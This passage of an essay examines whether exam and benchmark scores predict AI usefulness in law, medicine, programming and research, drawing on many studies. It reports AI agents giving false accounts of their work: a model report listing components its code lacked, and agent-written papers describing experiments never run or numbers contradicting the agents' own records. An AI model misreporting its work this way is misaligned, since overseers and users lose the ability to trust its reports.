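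5. That ability carries over to the work.

GPT-4's pass on the bar exam meets the first three well enough. The margin was wide, the essay questions were newer than nearly all of its training data, and it passed with plain prompts as well as helpful ones. The other two are that the exam tested legal ability and that the candidate will have the same ability in the office. A firm that hires a newly qualified lawyer assumes both without stating them, but for a model both need evidence.

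### What an exam leaves out

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* explains the underlying principle that a score means nothing by itself and matters only for the conclusions people can draw from it. A candidate who saw the exam the night before may get every question right, but examiners disqualify them because the mark no longer supports any conclusion.

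Exams for people can be short because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can apply the rules of evidence to a made-up railway accident has usually spent years reading cases and arguing about them. Examiners also don't need to test abilities that every candidate has, such as remembering what a client said last week, asking for a missing document or noticing that a court decision doesn't exist.

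A little statistics shows what goes wrong when the candidate is a machine. Suppose that exam scores and later performance at work have a correlation of r among human candidates, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The best estimate for a candidate is then

expected performance = r × exam score.

If the correlation r between exam scores and job performance is 0.5 (an invented figure), a candidate two standard deviations above average on the exam should be about one standard deviation above average at work. But r describes a particular group of people and depends on the schooling, memory and common sense they share. A model doesn't belong to that group, so the formula can't be used to estimate its performance at work.

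Narayanan and Kapoor made this case against GPT-4's exam results in 2023. In AI Snake Oil they credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity for bots. They also argue that a model has been trained on so many similar questions that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. The bar exam, they add, rewards subject knowledge, which models are good at, and neglects practical skills, which are harder to test. They write that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily work.

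The first part of the argument has held up less well than the second, because a better model can fix shallow reasoning but can't change the fact that an exam leaves out client interviews. As evidence of shallow reasoning, they cited a business-school question from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong after Mitchell changed details in a way that wouldn't fool a person. A reader soon replied that GPT-4 had answered the altered question correctly every time.

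Benchmarks built for models often have the same weakness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks selected from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
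| A comparison with human results | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Error margins or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, which is a particular problem for tests of broad qualities such as harmlessness. The reviewers also use AIME to show how a good exam for people can mislead about a model. Contestants have no calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers.

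The counts show how rarely researchers check validity, not that the tests are invalid. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics and object mainly to treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The experts also had to make many judgement calls. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

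### The case for trusting the scores

Language models rank in much the same order from one test to the next, which would be unlikely if each test measured only the knack of passing that test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests.

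The team also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For every pair of benchmarks, it made one set of predictions using a single ability score per model and another using a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The improvement rose to 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect when two benchmarks measure different qualities.

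Defenders of exam scores can take this as support, since a model that does well on one test of ability will probably do well on others. But it also means a test with "reasoning" in its name may not measure reasoning in particular. Format also matters, since benchmarks on which a language model marks free answers produced similar rankings whatever their subject. Desai and colleagues left out any test that takes more than one exchange or needs a human marker, which excludes most of what people do at work.

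Programming gives the defender a better argument. Scores on SWE-bench had risen sharply by the end of 2024, and about a year later even Marcus conceded that the newest systems needed far less supervision. We would expect usefulness to follow scores in this way if the test measures real ability.

Low scores also tend to be easier to interpret than high ones. A model that fixes one reported bug in fifty, given the code and a fair set-up, won't be much use to a maintainer, but one that fixes most of them might be, depending on what the tests leave out. Researchers can find out whether a high score carries over to real work by giving that work to models, or to people using them.

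### Medicine: the patient has to ask

The most thorough study of transfer concerns medical advice. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

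The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model, and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model talks to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
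| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The group without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a correct condition compared with people who used one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3%, while the people using them scored below 44.2%.

The table shows two separate losses. About 26 points were lost between the full scenario and the conversation, often because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the team read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a right answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. People's final lists were 39% correct, so they did little better than someone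 picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made their own mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The team also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models mostly passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the team replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, the results were better than the real ones and only weakly related to them.

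Much of a doctor's work is examining the patient, picking out the facts that matter and writing them down in order, and a licensing exam question comes with that work already done. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested models from 2024 on people given imaginary symptoms, so their percentages may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026 or to worried patients. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full case description.

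Trained users can do far better. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students knew more than the British participants about which findings to report and which suggestions to believe. The cases were also hard enough for help to make a large difference. But training does not guarantee a large benefit. The Oxford team cites an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

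In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that comes closer to a doctor's job. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts who propose and challenge diagnoses, as Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes. It has to ask for the evidence it wants, and the simulation adds up the cost of the tests. The Korean report *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026) gives the results:

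| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference works | Doctors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set, from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

This is a much better test than MedQA because the model has to ask for evidence, which a licensing exam does not require. The comparison group is its weak point, because the doctors were generalists and hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The Korean report credits this objection to TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

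*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It was not a language model, but a language model could also do well in tests and then perform much worse in real work.

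### Software: passing tests and saving time

METR ran the best-known trial of AI help for programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

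This result became the standard reply to high coding scores, but it covers a narrow case. The developers had worked on these projects for years, so they had little to learn from a model and had a great deal of unwritten knowledge that it lacked. Their misjudgment of their own speed may be the more lasting finding, because much of the evidence that AI is useful consists of people saying it saves them time.

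METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. But many developers would no longer do certain tasks without AI and didn't submit them, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI probably helps most. METR therefore thinks the real time savings were larger. Refusing to work without a tool is some evidence that it's useful, although developers in the first trial, in 2025, would also have said that AI was helping them.

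METR also checked whether project maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench's tests. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 model-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human patches. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would. Many of the rejected patches might become acceptable after a few rounds of revision, though someone would have to review them and write the comments.

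A model's own account of its work cannot replace a review. In the Microsoft experiment on building a reusable data table, Ma and colleagues compared the models' reports of what they had delivered with the code. In one run, GPT-5.5's report listed a complete set of components for sorting, selecting and resizing, but the code was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. It still passed 221 of the 222 tests. In other runs, the researchers disabled the unused libraries, and the test results did not change.

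### Law: real cases and unclear clients

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. No bar exam screens for this, because candidates write essays from memory without having to find real cases, and very few law graduates would make up half a dozen judgments.

Legal publishers responded with research tools that look up real documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on about 200 legal questions. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, which had passed the bar exam, did so 43% of the time on its own. Looking up documents reduced these errors, but a lawyer still had to check every citation, which is much of what makes legal research slow.

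In remarks quoted by NYSBA, Martínez argues that GPT-4's weaker essay results on the bar exam suggest that models struggle with tasks closer to a lawyer's daily work. Six essays with uncertain marks are weak support for such a broad claim. A direct test of those tasks is better evidence.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, built a benchmark from Chinese legal practice, with 850 questions and about 12,500 marking points. Some questions imitate a first meeting with a client who is upset, leaves out facts and misuses legal terms, for instance by claiming to be a victim of fraud when the law would call the scheme illegal fundraising. A good answer asks about the missing facts that decide the case. None of the ten models did well overall.

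The marking points matter as much as the questions. In one of the team's examples, a divorced couple who still live together argue about lottery winnings. A marker without a detailed scheme gave the model's answer 76.5 points out of 80, while a marker with one gave it 49 because it missed a relevant article of the civil code and one of the legal arguments. A client, who has no marking scheme, could miss gaps like these in an answer that reads well. However, a language model also did the marking for the main results, and the team had to align it with human experts first.

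As in medicine, trained users get more out of the models. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six realistic assignments with and without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the students' productivity by between 34% and 140% on most of the assignments. A tool that searches legal sources raised it by similar amounts and introduced fewer fabrications.

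### Forty-four occupations and 240 freelance jobs

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, including nursing, accounting and property management. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals then compared a model's output with a human's without knowing which was which. OpenAI reports how often they judged the model's output to be at least as good as the human's.

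| Model | Reported | At least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

If a model and a professional were equally good and a share t of comparisons ended in ties, the score would be (1 + t)/2, somewhat more than 50%. By this measure, the models passed the professionals in late 2025. Their scores also rose along with scores on ordinary benchmarks, which supports the view that models that lead on tests also lead on more practical tasks.

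The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives very different results. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and the best published score was still about 4% in early 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 4% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

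Scores on two benchmarks of paid work can differ this much partly because the tasks are different. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average and comes with a complete brief and the necessary files. The result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many freelance projects end in a 3D model or a finished video, where one corrupt file or missing part ruins the whole job. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 83% of the time, independently, it completes the whole project 0.83^10, or about 16%, of the time.

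GDPval also doesn't test the ability to find out what a client wants. When a client forgets to mention a second bank account, an accountant has to notice that something is missing, but a GDPval brief already includes all the information needed.

### Work without an answer key

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where a program can check the result, but describes "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. Newsroom America gives the usual explanation that reinforcement learning, which produced the recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check immediately whether an answer is right. Nobody can tell that quickly whether a new direction for research was a good choice.

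Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes how Kapoor's team tested this with what it calls a shadow evaluation. The team took the research questions behind two new machine learning papers and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a kind of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing per question to do the research and write a paper. The original authors then marked the results.

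The system's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was good. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a plausible review of earlier research and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It also kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing power unused.

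Two papers make a small sample, and the markers were judging work that competed with their own, but larger tests support the same conclusion. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, which is a strict standard. More seriously, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

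In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A program can check this result, so the lack of an answer key can't be the whole difficulty, and coming up with the idea seems to be hard in itself.

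Some experts told Nature, in a report carried by Huxiu, that Kapoor's system lacked guard rails and that a stricter scaffold would solve part of the problem. The objection is fair, because scaffolds have added a lot on other benchmarks. Kapoor's team is improving their scaffold and plans to test again. There is also evidence that models are catching up on judgement. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis which found that AI's ability to direct its own experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts.

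These results are better evidence that a gap exists between the two kinds of task than that the gap is growing. To show growth, someone would have to run the same open-ended test on several generations of models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

At OpenAI, the company's own agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but a quarter of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The success rates differ by a factor of about three, even though these are all jobs at one company and many involve code.

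Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with METR's time horizons. At 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements. Real tasks also have a history that a newcomer, human or machine, would not know. But even if the ratios were five times too large, a model with an eight-hour horizon on benchmarks would have a horizon of only about an hour on real work at the same success rate.

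In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), a reply to Kapoor and colleagues, the consultant Mark Neely argues that capability now rarely holds organisations back, and that approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms matter more. The British medical trial partly fits that view, since the models could answer correctly but people couldn't get those answers from them. But rules and habits had nothing to do with why 114 papers failed the integrity check.
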